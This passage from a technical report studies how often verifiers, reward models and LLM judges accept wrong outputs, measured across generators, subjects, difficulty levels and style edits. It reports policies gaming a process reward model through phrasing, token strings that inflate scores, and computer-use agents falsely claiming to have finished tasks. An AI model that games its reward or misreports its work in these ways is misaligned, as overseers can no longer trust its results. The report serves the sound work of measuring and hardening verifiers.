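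Iyengar's result is also narrow. It covers only two 2024 generators from the same family, and a wider gap in ability might produce errors that reward models can't distinguish from right answers. The comparison also counts only which generator had the higher rate, not the size of the difference, so a particular reward model's FPR could have risen a lot even though the 19 showed no common direction.

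A developer therefore can't assume that resetting the threshold is enough. Resetting it requires labelled right answers from the new generator, and checking whether the FPR has recovered requires labelled wrong ones. Iyengar recommends measuring the verifier again whenever the generator changes, including when a policy changes during training. This takes more work as generators improve, because wrong outputs become harder to find.

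### Newer generators

Tests with more recent models mostly agree, though generator strength doesn't explain everything. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve olympiad problems and then check one another's solutions step by step, with labels from human experts. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest generator, with only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72, and its errors were the easiest for all three verifiers to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, although GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. Generator accuracy may therefore not predict which model will get the most errors past a verifier.

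*HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether verifiers can spot false citations. A program made some of these by altering real citations, and GPT-5.1 wrote 90 others. Two LLM verifiers accepted 6% to 13% of the altered citations and 27% to 28% of those GPT-5.1 wrote. These are false positive rates as this report uses the term, but *HALLMARK* uses "false positive" for the opposite error, marking a real citation as false. The margin of error for the 90 GPT-5.1 citations is about 9 points, which is too small to explain the gap.

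The citation results give more reason to doubt AceMath-7B-RM's FPR of 2.0%, which was also measured on artificial errors. The olympiad and citation studies both used generators older than the strongest models of late 2026, whose errors may be even harder to catch.

### Leniency towards a model's own outputs

Developers often have a model check its own answers because this needs no second model. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives results for two models built on Llama 3.1 that checked their own first attempts at MATH-500.

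| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy before checking | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 266 of 295 (90%) | 70 of 205 (34%) | 59% | 79% |
| 70B | 385 of 385 (100%) | 100 of 115 (87%) | 77% | 79% |

The larger model solved many more problems, but its accepted answers were no more accurate than the smaller model's. Its check accepted nearly every answer, so it raised accuracy by about 2 points, compared with 20 for the smaller model's check.

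These figures don't show that the 70B model favours its own work, because it is also a stronger generator and another verifier might have accepted just as many of its wrong answers. The same problem affects a much larger comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and compared each verifier's FPR on its own answers, on those from the same model family and on those from other families. Verifiers that were better at solving the problems had higher FPRs on their own and their family's answers, but slightly lower ones on other families' answers.

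Training in reasoning also raised the FPR of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models on their own answers. The same training made them better at solving problems, by 35 points on average for Qwen3, so their remaining errors were probably harder to detect. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why such a model gains little from checking its own answers. It often checks its work while solving the problem, so a second check looks for errors that the first one missed. They searched for phrases like "let me check" and found that Qwen3 models check themselves in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

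Pairs of different models provide better evidence of bias. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. This held within and across model families. A verifier from another family is therefore usually safer, although strong models may resemble one another simply because they are strong.

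*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, separates the two explanations with a regression on wrong answers alone. The regression estimates how much the odds of acceptance change when the verifier and generator are the same model, controlling for each verifier's general leniency, how convincing each generator's errors are, and differences between datasets and questions. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise an FPR from 30% to 39%. The paper names shared blind spots and a familiar answer style as possible reasons a model would accept its own errors more readily.

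The results for the three models in the olympiad test show why this adjustment matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. This could be leniency towards itself, but GPT-5 also caught fewer errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own, so Gemini's errors may just be hard to spot. Gemini did show some sign of favouritism on correct steps, accepting 93% of its own but only 85% of GPT-5's.

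A model may also accept an error that it can recognise. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that models often write an invalid step in a formal proof and then reject the same inference when given it in isolation. Checking steps separately might catch some errors a model misses when it reads its whole solution.

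## Testing on new subjects, harder problems and longer outputs

A verifier can receive unfamiliar inputs even if the generator never changes, because users ask new questions. A developer who tested a verifier on competition mathematics may later use it for chemistry, harder problems, or an agent that takes a hundred steps. To learn which of these changes raises the false positive rate, a tester needs to compare two sets of questions that differ in only one of these respects, using the same generator, threshold and labelling standard.

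Subject and difficulty are easy to confuse. If the chemistry questions are also harder than the mathematics questions, either difference could explain a worse result. One remedy is to pick questions that the generator solves equally often in each subject. Both sets then have the same base rate of correct answers, so any change in precision comes from the scorer.

### New subjects

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind. They trained a process reward model and an outcome reward model on competition mathematics, then tested both on more than 200 questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, and from the AMC mathematics contests. The exams were newer than the models' pretraining data, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. With 100 candidates per question, the process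 reward model's top choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting, which submits the most common answer.

Lightman and colleagues concluded that the process reward model tolerates a modest amount of distribution shift. The outcome reward model, however, did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams (69% against 80% in calculus). Its overall lead over majority voting came from the AMC questions, which most resemble its training data.

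Iyengar reports a clearer failure with Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many weak verifiers into one. Choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score solved 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, depending on the number of candidates, while selection by LLM judges solved about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the candidate with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

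The generator solves fewer GPQA questions, so the fall from about 90% to 43% doesn't show that Weaver got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The change in the two selectors' ranking is better evidence, since both chose among answers from the same generator. A developer who chose the better selector on MATH-500 would have had the worse one on GPQA. The change of subject may not be the only reason. GPQA is also harder, and its multiple-choice format lets a generator reach the right option through poor reasoning, which a good scorer of reasoning might mark down.

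### Two errors in a process reward model's estimates

A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels has an extra problem with new inputs. Its labels record how often one particular generator reached the right answer from each step, and another generator may have a different chance of success from the same place. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. Let *c* be a problem with a partial solution, *r*(*c*) the PRM's score, and *q*(*c*) the true probability of finishing correctly. Generator 1 produced the training labels, and generator 2 is the one now in use. Then

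$$r(c) - q_2(c) = \underbrace{\big(r(c) - q_1(c)\big)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\big(q_1(c) - q_2(c)\big)}_{\text{generator mismatch}}$$

Suppose generator 1 would finish correctly 70% of the time, generator 2 would do so only 40% of the time, and the PRM predicts 75%. For generator 2, the PRM's score is 35 points too high, with 5 points from estimation error and 30 from the mismatch between the generators. More training data of the same kind could remove only the 5 points of estimation error.

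The mismatch term changes sign if generator 2 is the stronger model, so it can't explain why verifiers accept more of a strong generator's errors. It is also zero at the end of a solution, because a final answer is right or wrong whichever model wrote it. A selector that uses only the last step's score therefore avoids the term, but one that uses the lowest score or the product of all the scores doesn't.

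Qiao and colleagues measured both terms with a PRM built on InternVL3-8B, a model that reads images and text. They trained it on a large collection of visual reasoning problems but left out one source, Geometry3K. Its errors varied but centred on zero for new examples from a source it had trained on, and were substantially larger on Geometry3K. The labels in both tests had the same origin as the training labels, so Qiao and colleagues attribute these errors to estimation alone.

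They then estimated the true chances of success by having a weaker generator, InternVL2.5-2B, finish each partial solution 16 times. The PRM's scores were now too high on average, both for a familiar source (UniGeo) and for an unfamiliar one (MathVision). The overestimate was larger on MathVision, but that test combines an unfamiliar source with a change of generator. Repeating it with the generator that produced the training labels would show how much of the overestimate came from the change of generator.

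Another test used the larger InternVL3-8B to finish the solutions. The average gap between predicted and observed success was 15 percentage points on MathVista, 27 on MMStar, 29 on a version of MathVerse that puts the question in the image, and 32 on MathVision. Nearly all the squared error came from scores that were too high.

The harm this does depends on the selection rule. Adding 30 points to every score lets many more wrong candidates past a fixed threshold, but best-of-N still picks the same candidate because the order is unchanged. With 16 candidates per question, selection with the PRM scored 3.3 points higher than majority voting on MathVerse and 1 point higher on MathVista, but about 1 point lower on MMStar and MathVision. The PRM's results varied by about a point between training runs, so only the MathVerse difference is clear.

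### Harder problems

ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find errors in mathematical solutions at several levels of difficulty. Various language models wrote the step-by-step solutions to problems from four sets: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level). Each solution has a label that gives its first wrong step or marks it as correct throughout. The scorer gets credit only if it names exactly that step, or reports no error when the solution is correct.

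In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested two scorers built on Qwen2.5-14B. One was the model itself, used as a judge. The other was uPRM, a process reward model they trained from that model's probabilities, without correctness labels.

| Problem set | Judge: first error found | Judge: correct solution passed | uPRM: first error found | uPRM: correct solution passed |
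|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37% | 75% | 44% | 89% |
| MATH | 33% | 61% | 41% | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | 22% | 46% | 35% | 55% |
| Omni-MATH | 19% | 44% | 34% | 48% |

Both scorers found fewer errors as the problems got harder, which suggests that false positives become more common. But in a study of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend in the true negative rate as difficulty changed in any of the three subjects, although verifiers accepted more right answers on easier problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of right answers across the 15 models, and split the problems into four equal groups.

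The verifiers in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged whole answers, so rejecting a wrong answer for a bad reason counted as a success. On ProcessBench, a scorer gets no credit if it objects to a sound step before the real error, even though it would have rejected the solution. The table shows that such false alarms become common on hard problems. The judge objected to 25% of the correct GSM8K solutions and 56% of the correct Omni-MATH ones.

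A rough calculation shows how much false alarms on earlier steps could lower the share of first errors found. Suppose a scorer is equally likely to raise a false alarm at every sound step, and the first error comes halfway through a solution of typical length. The chance of reaching the error without a false alarm is then the square root of the share of correct solutions passed. Dividing the share of first errors found by this chance estimates how often the scorer detects an error it reaches.

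| Problem set | Judge: estimated recognition | uPRM: estimated recognition |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 47% |
| MATH | 42% | 48% |
| OlympiadBench | 32% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH | 29% | 49% |

False alarms could account for all of uPRM's decline. Even if the first error comes a third of the way through instead, its estimated recognition of errors falls only from 46% to 43%. False alarms explain less than half of the judge's decline. Its estimated recognition still falls by a third, from 43% to 29%, which looks like a real loss of ability to detect errors in harder mathematics.

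The difference in task may explain part of the conflict, but not all of it. Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These models also judged whole answers, but in all three subjects their true negative rates rose as problems got easier.

Harder problems may raise the false positive rate by making errors harder to see, but also lower it by making verifiers reject more answers of every kind. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's. In the hard group, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it wrongly rejected an answer. A verifier that reached a wrong answer would also reject most wrong candidates, except those that made the same mistake. If the two effects roughly cancel for ordinary verifiers, the true negative rate would stay flat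 as difficulty rises.

Iyengar's results fit this account. On GPQA, LLM judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, on questions that seem to have been easier for the generator. The rank correlation for wrong answers was 0.65. A verifier of software patches was also more lenient on easy issues. Each result came from a single generator, whereas the difficulty groups in the larger study mixed wrong answers from all 15 of its generators. Strong generators seldom fail on easy problems, so more of the wrong answers there came from weak generators, whose errors are easier to catch. This could hide some leniency on easy problems.

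The ProcessBench results could settle part of this without new labels. For each set, a tester would divide the number of flawed solutions in which the scorer reports no error by the total number of flawed solutions. This rate would measure acceptance of the whole solution, as Zhou and colleagues do. One difference would remain, since ProcessBench counts a solution with a right answer but a wrong step as flawed, while Zhou and colleagues count it as right.

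Even if the false positive rate doesn't change, precision falls on hard problems because the generator is right less often. A stronger verifier may not help much on the hardest problems. On hard mathematics, the average of the true positive and true negative rates levelled off at about 65% as verifiers became more capable. On hard questions about reasoning from a text, that average was below 50%, so verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

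### Judging computer-use agents

The evidence a judge needs can change with the task. A computer-use agent carries out instructions by clicking, typing and running commands, and a judge must decide from a record of the run whether the agent finished the task. The agent's final message may be false, and the record may not show the file or setting needed to check it.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, built a test for such judges. Agents from four model families attempted human-written tasks on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three annotators labelled each run separately, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The final set has 440 successful runs and 579 failed ones. A second, harder set of 284 runs, 70% of them failures, comes mostly from runs the annotators disagreed about. For each run, the 27 judges saw the instruction, the agent's written reasoning and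 actions, and the last five screenshots.

| Judge | FPR, full set | TPR, full set | FPR, hard set | TPR, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 91% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 92% | 32% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 96% | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 97% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task as finished, and this mistake made up two-thirds of all errors. On the hard set, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted almost everything, so its verdict was uninformative. The hard-set rates are higher than a typical user would see, because Sun and colleagues chose runs that human readers had disagreed about.

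A judge that works for one question about an agent's run may also fail on another. The best of the judges, GPT-5.5, scored 63.5% when grading how efficiently a successful agent had worked and whether it had stayed within its instructions. Giving every run the same grade would score 50%.

Sun and colleagues also trained their own judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, on nearly 100,000 examples, about two-fifths of them failures. Its FPR on the full set was 14%, down from 40% for the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, but its TPR also fell, from 99% to 87%. They then tested it on three older benchmarks, OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, none of which supplied training data.

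On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more failures than general Qwen judges of up to 397 billion parameters. Training raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, from 79% to 86% on OSReward, its own test set, but left it roughly unchanged on the older benchmarks. The training made the judge stricter everywhere, but improved its ability to tell success from failure mainly on runs like those in OSReward.

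### Longer runs

Long runs give an agent more chances to fail and a judge more to check. Sun and colleagues pooled the verdicts of eight judges on OSWorld and found that 88% of the judges' errors were false positives. For runs of more than 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and what they call the false positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37.

These false positive rates are probably shares of all verdicts, whereas the standard definition is a share of failed runs. For the shorter runs, 76% accuracy means that 24 of every 100 verdicts are wrong. If 20 of those are false positives and 4 are false negatives, false positives make up 83% of the errors. For the long runs, they make up 37 of 43 errors, or 86%. Both shares are close to the reported 88%, which supports this reading. The standard false positive rate would then be higher. For example, if 40% of the shorter runs failed,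 it would be 50% for those runs.

This also weakens the evidence that length itself makes judges more lenient. Agents fail more often on long tasks, and in OSReward the failed runs were much longer. A judge with an FPR of 60% at every length would produce both published figures if a third of the short runs and 62% of the long ones had failed. A tester could separate the two explanations by grouping only the failed runs by length and comparing the share the judge accepts in each group. Some apparent false positives may also be labelling errors, because the OSWorld checking programs that supplied the labels are imperfect.

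Sun and colleagues blame the use of only the last five screenshots, which can't confirm that the agent completed every part of a long task. If a task requires changing a setting early on and saving a document at the end, for example, the final screens would show only the saved document. A judge of a long written proof, by contrast, has the whole argument.

Their other experiments only partly support this explanation. Varying the number of final screenshots from one to 16 changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. That test covered OSReward runs of all lengths, so it could have missed a benefit for long ones. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 23% of verdicts.

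Judges therefore seem to depend heavily on the agent's own account. In one run, the task required the command "git status", which lists changes to a software project. The agent said the task was complete, but the command never appeared in the terminal. This was visible on the screen, so more screenshots would not have fixed the problem.

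## Testing whether the scorer rewards style instead of validity

A judge that accepts an agent's claim to have run "git status" is relying on what the agent wrote, regardless of whether it ran the command. A tester can measure how much a scorer depends on the writing by editing outputs and rescoring them.

### The paired-edit test

In a paired-edit test, the tester changes one thing in an output and compares the scores before and after. The score should stay the same if the edit changes the wording but keeps the logic, and fall if it breaks the logic, even with the wording kept. Both versions come from the same generator and share nearly all their text, so differences in subject or difficulty can't explain the result.

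*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a rewording pair and a logic-breaking pair. The rewording changes "Compute the sum of the first three terms" to "Add the initial three numbers together" and leaves the calculation 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 unchanged. The logic-breaking edit adds a false assumption, that *a* and *b* are both greater than 20, just before the solution computes a remainder, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

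To measure a false positive rate, the tester should start from valid solutions that the scorer accepts, break each one, and report the share of broken versions that the scorer still accepts. An average change in score doesn't give this rate, because even a large fall, such as from 0.95 to 0.60, leaves a broken solution above a threshold of 0.5. Rewording is most informative on invalid solutions, because a valid solution that already scores 0.97 has almost no room to rise. If polishing the prose moves a wrong solution from rejected to accepted, style alone has produced a false positive.

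Breaking the logic of a step to test a scorer can give misleading results if the step then conflicts with the solution's final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines studies that corrupt a model's written reasoning to see which parts matter. In models of about 7 billion parameters, corrupting the end of the text, where the answer appears, had about seven times the effect of corrupting the middle. The paper warns that a process reward model may likewise reward steps for agreeing with the stated answer. Such a scorer would give the broken step a low score for conflicting with the answer, which would make it look as if it were checking logic. A tester can guard against this by including solutions whose later steps and answer follow consistently from the error.

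### Edits to two process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues ran the test on two open PRMs for mathematics, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They had GPT-4o make eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench solutions. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Desired change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
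| Rewording | none | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Wordier steps | none | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Terser steps | none | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | none | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| False assumption added | large fall | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Numbers in the question changed | large fall | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Unrelated question substituted | large fall | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
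| Question removed | large fall | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Rewording changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. The checking procedure may have made the scores look slightly more stable than they were. GPT-4o checked every pair, but people inspected only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5 and removed the faulty ones, so faulty rewordings that barely changed the score were more likely to remain.

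The two PRMs differed most on solutions corrupted with a false assumption. Given the average change for each model, a solution that scored 0.90 would fall to 0.12 with Qwen but only to 0.75 with Skywork, which would still pass a threshold of 0.5. Qwen also missed some of the corrupted solutions. Tiwari and colleagues describe a spike of scores that fell by a full point and a second group that hardly moved. If every score did one or the other, Qwen's average change of −0.78 would mean that 22% of the corrupted solutions kept their score.

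Part of the gap between the PRMs may come from how step scores were combined into one number. For the Qwen model, Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score, so one low-scoring step gives the whole solution a low score. For the Skywork model, they used the last step's score, which estimates the chance of a correct answer. An assumption that the solution never uses may not change that chance. The result is still a failure for anyone who needs valid derivations, but it is weaker evidence about whether the Skywork model can recognise wrong answers.

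The results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. In the main text, Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork model reliably penalises the mismatch, with most score changes near −0.8, and that the Qwen model largely misses it. In their appendix table, however, the Qwen model's average score falls further, by 0.32 compared with 0.20 for the Skywork model. Both accounts of the Qwen model could be correct, since a cluster of changes near zero with a long tail of large drops could average −0.32. The accounts of the Skywork model conflict, because with a mean change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. It therefore remains unknown which PRM handles mismatched questions better.

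In the table, the Qwen model penalised changed numbers far more than a completely different question, and its scores hardly changed when the question was removed. This may be because it was trained to find the first wrong step. The step "3 + 3 = 6" is correct whatever the question, but it conflicts with a question that now gives the distance as 8 miles.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs mainly detect fluency. Falls of 0.78 and 0.85 are hard to reconcile with that as a general claim. Their results better support the narrower claim that each PRM catches some kinds of broken logic and misses others, and that its stability under rewording doesn't indicate which kinds it catches.

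### Why indifference to rewording is weak evidence

Passing the rewording test shows only that a scorer's scores don't depend on the features the rewording changed. A scorer that gave every solution 0.9 would pass, and so would one that relied on features that survive rewording, such as the number of steps or a stated final answer.

Rewording by GPT-4o also replaces one fluent text with another, so a scorer that rewarded fluency above everything else would give both versions the same high score. To detect that preference, a tester would have to compare fluent solutions with clumsy ones that make the same argument.

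Results on individual steps confirm that a PRM can ignore wording and still miss errors. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested several PRMs on PRMBench, a set of solutions with faulty steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, apparently the one Tiwari and colleagues used, accepted 95% of the right steps and 69% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o, used as a judge, accepted 83% of the right steps and 42% of the wrong ones. The false assumptions that GPT-4o inserted may have been easier to spot than PRMBench's errors, so a good result on one kind of broken logic doesn't carry over to another.

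Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the labelled steps are correct, but only 14% of the solutions are fully correct. A model that learns from each step separately can do well on such data by approving most steps that look plausible.

How steady the scores stay under rewording also depends on how the tester changes the text. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited 4,687 solutions, about half of them with planted errors, and scored them with five PRMs. When they inserted steps that only restated or rechecked earlier ones, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score rose by more than 10% for 47.6% of the solutions. Tiwari and colleagues had found that longer text had almost no effect on the same model's scores, but they lengthened sentences within existing steps.

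Extra steps matter when the solution's score is the average of its step scores. If a solution has *k* steps with average score *r̄*, and an edit adds *m* steps with average score *r*′, the overall score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(r' - \bar r)$$

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, an average of 0.70. Adding two restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.78, although the faulty step is still there. If the solution were scored by its lowest step instead, its score would stay at 0.2. A developer can therefore remove this weakness by changing the scoring rule, without retraining the PRM, though other weaknesses remain.

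The 47.6% can include very small changes, since a rise from 0.020 to 0.023 counts as more than 10%. For another PRM, Math-Shepherd, restating steps raised 22.4% of scores by more than 10%, but the average score fell slightly. The correlation between its scores and correctness fell by 0.13 from an initial 0.38. Neutral filler lowered the correlation by only 0.01, so added length alone doesn't explain the larger drop.

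Reordering whole steps, while keeping each step after those it depends on, raised a Skywork PRM's scores by more than 10% for 30% of solutions. Tiwari and colleagues had reordered only clauses within a step. Human annotators judged that reordering steps had damaged 11.3% of a sample, compared with 3.6% for restatements. Damage should lower a score, so it can't explain the increases, but it may explain some of the lost correlation with correctness.

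Reward models that score whole responses can have much less stable accuracy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes reWordBench, a benchmark which applies 28 edits that mostly preserve meaning. Even minor edits cause large drops in accuracy.

### How much of a policy's reward was style

Tiwari and colleagues also used rewording to find out what a policy had learned. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, using the score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the only reward. During training the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%, or about one problem in 30.

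They then compared scores on the 2025 AIME, which the policy had not trained on. The original model's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's averaged 0.641. When the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions, the average fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. This split is right only if rewording changes nothing but style. If the rewriting model dropped a step or garbled a formula, part of the 0.169 loss was a fair penalty for worse content. With the larger Skywork PRM, rewording ordinary solutions lowered their scores by 0.02 on average. Subtracting that from the 0.169 would reduce the style share to 38%.

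A better check would also reword the original model's solutions. If their average fell from 0.246 to 0.200, for example, the gain between the two reworded sets would be 0.272, or 69% of the original gain, so style would account for the other 31%. Tiwari and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The 43% could also understate how much of the gain comes from style. Rewording a sentence usually leaves the number of steps, the amount of notation and the overall layout in place, and a policy can learn to exploit all of these. The 57% of the gain that survived may therefore not reflect better reasoning, and with accuracy this low, most of it probably doesn't. The 43% is best read as a rough estimate of how much of the gain one kind of rewording removes.

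The experiment does show that a PRM's stability on ordinary text may not carry over to a trained policy's outputs. Rewording lowered scores by 0.169 on those outputs, about eight times as much as on ordinary solutions. The PRMs were different sizes, which may explain some of the difference, but training a policy for high scores can also push it toward phrasings that earn them. Testers should repeat the rewording test on outputs from the end of training.

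It is less clear how far the 43% applies elsewhere. It comes from one training run, in which the policy and the PRM each had 1.5 billion parameters. The problems were far too hard for the policy, so it had little chance of raising its score by solving them. With a stronger policy or easier problems, a larger share of the gains might have come from better solutions. A second run, with the Qwen PRM as the reward, doesn't provide another estimate because the policy ended up writing only an opening sentence with no content.

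Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings worked very well against the smallest PRM but had little or no effect on the two larger ones.

### Length, confidence, formatting and familiar phrasing

Paired edits can also isolate a single feature. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models that score whole responses. Four were recent models near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

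The length test used a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a set of GSM8K problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. A language model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the correct answer equally often at either length. The confidence test used questions from four datasets and compared correct answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with incorrect answers stated directly.

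| Reward model | Wrong answer beats short right answer | Wrong answer beats long right answer | Extra wins for wrong answers when the right one is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.5% | 16.3% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 20.7% | 32.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 15.1% | 29.0% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 18.8% | 43.8% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.8% | 32.3% | 27.1 points |

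DeBERTa seems to improve with longer answers, but it does no better than chance when the lengths are similar. It was probably choosing the longer text, in which case it would be just as likely to choose a long wrong answer. The four recent models have the opposite problem, and Fein and colleagues think this is because their developers went too far in curating the training data to remove a preference for length. When the right answer was long, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the wrong one higher more than twice as often as before.

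The experiment left out long wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often padding leads the scorer to accept a wrong answer. The edit was also extreme, nearly tripling the length. Among 64 ordinary answers to the same GSM8K question, the correlation between length and reward averaged about 0.08 in absolute value. Length probably determines few choices among a generator's normal outputs, although a policy in training could make its outputs much longer or shorter.

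The penalty for hedging was larger and more consistent. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged right one 73.5% of the time. When both versions gave the same wrong answer, it preferred the direct one in more than 99% of cases, although a reward model that detected the error should have preferred the hedged one. There were exceptions to this pattern. For example, AllenAI-Llama-8B usually preferred hedged wrong answers on one set of general questions.

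Adding confident words has a smaller effect on PRMs. When Shihab and colleagues inserted phrases like "clearly" and "by definition" into solutions, the Qwen PRM's score rose by more than 10% for 13.9% of solutions. The other four PRMs' scores rose that much for 3% to 10% of solutions. This doesn't conflict with the result on hedges, because a hedge qualifies the answer itself, while "clearly" adds nothing to the argument.

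The evidence on formatting comes from LLM judges. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) studied summaries from models trained against two judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. Converting paragraphs to bullet points and adding headings raised scores by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08. The edits kept the length within 5%, so length can't explain the rise. The paper's examples use scores out of ten. If the 0.23 is on that scale, the increase is small and would matter mainly between candidates with similar scores. People rated only 87% of a sample of edited texts as equivalent to the originals, and both judge models are now old.

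Fein and colleagues measured how reward correlates with familiar phrasing, without editing the responses. For 4,800 responses, they calculated how much more probable each text was under one language model than under the median of nine others, then compared this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. Squaring them suggests that familiarity accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% for those models.

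This is weaker evidence of bias than the other results, because text that is typical of a good model may also be better text, which a reward model should score higher. Fein and colleagues could test this by having several models rewrite the same response, checking that the content stays the same, and comparing the rewards.

A tester can also edit the question and leave the answers alone. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model had ranked correctly, in 24% to 63% of cases the model switched to favoring the answer that agreed with the user. A test that edits only the answers would miss this source of false positives.

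### Verifiers of code patches

Software agents usually submit a patch, which is a set of code changes, and a record of how they produced it. Only the patch determines whether the problem is fixed. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier to read both the patch and the record and predict whether the patch was correct, without running the code. They used it to choose among 26 attempts by the same agent at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

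The verifier's choice was correct for 42.8% of problems. When Jain and colleagues trained a version on only the patch, this fell to 37.6%. They conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning, which can mislead it. In one example, it approved a wrong patch, and its internal attention was highest on two passages, the agent's statement that the fix worked and a checklist of what the agent had supposedly done.

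The drop of 5.2 points is not in itself evidence of a bias towards style, because the record also contains commands, error messages and test results, which a careful reviewer would want to see. A third version of the verifier scored 41.4%, but it's unclear whether it was given only the agent's thoughts or everything except them. The score would mean either that the thoughts alone are almost as useful as the full record, or that removing them lowers the score by only 1.4 points.

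Attention also shows where a model takes in information, but that information may not have decided its verdict. A better test would be to take runs with wrong patches, replace the agent's closing summary with a neutral description, and count how many acceptances become rejections. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) repeats the concern that verifiers that don't run the code can respond to surface cues, but it doesn't give a rate.

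When Sun and colleagues tested judges of computer-use agents, removing the agent's account of its actions lowered the judges' accuracy. Such an account can therefore be useful evidence while also causing false positives. A test that changed only the account's tone would isolate the harm, because deleting the whole account measures the net effect of both.

### Whether convincing explanations help a judge

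An explanation should make a right answer easier to confirm and a wrong one easier to reject. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Justified or Just Convincing?* by showing people and LLM judges answers with and without the generator's explanation.

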